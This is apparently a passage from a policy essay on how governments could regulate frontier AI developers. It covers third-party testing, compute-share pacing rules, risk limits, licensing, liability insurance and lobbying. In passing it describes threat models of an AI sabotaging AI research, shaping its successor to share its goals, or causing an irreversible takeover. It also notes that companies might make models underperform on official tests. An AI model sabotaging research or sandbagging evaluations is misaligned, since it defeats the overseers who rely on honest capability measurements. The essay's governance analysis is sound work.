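Penalties deter least in the decisive weeks, when a developer that expects to win control of the most valuable technology in history may put G in the trillions. A fine of 3% of this year's turnover is trivial beside that. Even the threat to close the company works only if the government can still close it afterwards. The government therefore needs a way to prevent the most dangerous acts, such as an inspector in the data centre or a rule that training can't start without permission.

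### Amodei's proposal for testing and blocking

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for binding rules modelled on the regulation of aircraft. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo testing by a qualified third party for four risks:

- hacking
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable, with safeguards against political favouritism. A government agency or licensed private firms could do the testing.

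This is much stronger than SB 53 because the developer would not write the test or decide whether it had passed. The main weakness is that the power covers deployment but not internal use. Amodei says stronger measures may become necessary if AI starts to look less like an aeroplane and more like nuclear material that somebody could turn into a weapon.

Amodei also gives the best argument against fixing safety rules in law. Anthropic has found that when it writes a rigid list of requirements for future models, unimportant items can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company can correct a bad policy in weeks, but Congress may take years. However, the same flexibility would let a developer back out. Giving an agency the power to update the rules would keep most of the flexibility and take the decision away from the company.

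### Rules for pacing

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four ways for the American government to slow AI progress, including on internal models.

The simplest measure is a temporary pause, during which a company must use all its computing power to serve outside customers. It could keep selling its current models but would have no computing power left to train new ones.

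A second option is to set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. A developer with a million chips would have to use 700,000 for customers and 250,000 for safety, leaving at most 50,000 to make its models more capable. Embedded evaluators would check the shares. Since almost any experiment can be called safety research, the developer would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. It could still use those chips for capabilities research, but it would be paying for work that its competitors could use for free.

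Alternatively, the government could let companies use an AI model to speed up their own research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before its makers could use it to build a successor. The rule would also delay the point when an AI is capable enough to sabotage AI research or to shape the next model to share its own goals.

The most ambitious option is a legal limit on risk. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum. The project's example is about 1% a month for each company. Three companies at that limit would together reach a 40% chance of takeover in around 17 months. This is far more risk than the aviation standard allows, which is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but it is less than the 75%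 risk the same example assumes from going at full speed. These numbers are illustrative, and the real ones are highly uncertain.

A risk limit rewards a developer for making its systems safer, whereas a limit on computing power treats careful and careless companies alike. But a risk limit is much easier to manipulate. The project expects companies to press the assessors for low estimates, and an official could press them for a high estimate to punish a company that the government dislikes. Raemon's point about specification is a weaker objection to a limit on computing power, because an auditor can count chips.

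The shares have loopholes too. A developer could generate training data in advance, or pay an outside firm to generate it on the chips reserved for customers. The project proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and relying on auditors and whistleblowers to catch violations. A company might also make its models underperform on official tests so that its progress looks slower than it is, though according to the project, auditors could probably detect this.

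### Licensing and insurance

Under most of these designs, the state has to find a danger before it can act. Licensing instead requires a developer to get permission before it starts, so an official who is unsure can wait. The charter in the Sanders bill would work roughly this way, as nuclear licences do now. A developer that backed out of a safety condition would then risk losing its licence, and the table shows how powerful that threat could be.

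The threat has to be believable, though. If a hospital system or an army depends on a developer's models, a regulator will hesitate to close the company, and the company will know it. A smaller penalty would be more believable. For example, the regulator could suspend permission for new training runs but leave existing products on sale, which would do the developer serious harm with little effect on customers.

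Liability law can give a developer a financial reason to keep its safeguards. If a developer had to pay for any catastrophe it caused and carry insurance for it, the insurer would have its own reasons to inspect. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The insurer would charge at least $100 million a year. If a safeguard halved the risk, the premium could fall by $50 million, so spending $30 million on it would save the developer money. If the developer later dropped the safeguard, the insurer would raise the premium again or cancel the policy, and a developer without the required insurance would have to stop.

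Nuclear power is a precedent, since American plant operators must carry private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, up to a legal cap. AI laws mostly don't address who pays for harm. New York's amended act gives victims no new right to sue, and a developer can still argue that somebody else was responsible.

Insurance works better for large accidents than for extinction. Nobody would be left to make a claim after extinction, so an insurer would have no financial reason to charge for that risk. Even the damages from a survivable catastrophe could exceed everything the developer and its insurer own. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested making developers pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Courts could then charge developers for the larger risk before a catastrophe, but only if a smaller accident happens first.

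### Expertise, lobbying and relocation

All these designs need people who understand frontier AI, and developers can pay them far more than a government can. New York has given oversight to a department that supervises banks and insurers. The department knows how to inspect a reluctant company but will have to hire AI experts, and charging developers for its costs should help. Using third-party assessors widens the pool of experts, but the FRONTIER Act would let each developer hire its own verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient so that they are hired again. Under the bill, Congress's auditors would report on this conflict of interest every year. Having the regulator assign verifiers would do more to reduce it. Limits on computing power need the least expertise, which is a good reason to start with them.

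Lobbying can weaken a rule before it takes effect. California and New York both cut the maximum fines in their laws by 90% and dropped the strongest provisions before anyone had to comply. That doesn't prove that companies got their way, since Governor Hochul's complaint about vagueness may have been sincere and AI audit firms barely existed. But a developer that wants to be free to back out will find it easier to lobby for a weaker bill than to break the law later.

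The state laws put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, which protects small firms. But a laboratory that trained an enormous model and sold nothing would fall below California's revenue threshold and wouldn't need to publish a framework. Pacing rules can keep the leading companies ahead. If every company may use 5% of its chips for research, one with a million chips gets 50,000 and one with 100,000 gets 5,000. Someone who mainly fears extinction can accept that, but it gives the leaders a reason unrelated to safety to favour pacing.

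Moving away would not be enough to escape New York's act or the EU's. New York's applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, and the EU's to any on the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer would also have to give up its customers in those places. OpenAI has promised Bonta that it would stay in California. Relocation is a more serious threat when a developer uses a model only internally, because that model has no customers to lose. Even then, the company would need a country with enough chips and electricity, and the United States can restrict exports of the chips.

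China is the larger worry, though the AI Futures Project is less pessimistic about it than MIRI. It estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. The United States could therefore keep a domestic rule in place for at least several months without losing its lead.

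### Whether developers should help write the rules

Developers are already helping to create these laws and standards. Anthropic supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It also published its own legislative proposal with Amodei's June essay and promised substantial money to support it. In Europe, 13 independent experts wrote the code of practice with comments from over 1,000 organisations and individuals, including the developers it would cover.

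Some of this help is hard to replace because only a developer knows how its computing power shows up in its records, where copies of the weights usually end up, or which safety tests have turned out to be useless. Amodei's warning about rigid lists is an example of such knowledge. Officials can ask a developer for evidence, compare its account with what other companies tell them, and have an embedded evaluator check it.

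A developer's involvement in writing a rule becomes capture when the developer also decides how much the rule will restrict it, by choosing which models the rule covers, who may change it, and how large the penalty is. SB 53 gives developers much of this control by letting them write and rewrite their own frameworks. Under Amodei's proposal, developers would give up a great deal of control over releases, but regulators could not block internal use, the part of the business a frontier developer would least want them to stop. Amodei may simply think that releases are the right place to begin. Legislators can still use his advice on how to test a model and ask someone else what the law should cover.

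Publishing company drafts before they reach a congressional office would also help. Anthropic's federal bill became public only because somebody leaked it. The FRONTIER Act drew seven weeks of open criticism between its first draft and its introduction, and its sponsors used that time to narrow the clause critics disliked most.
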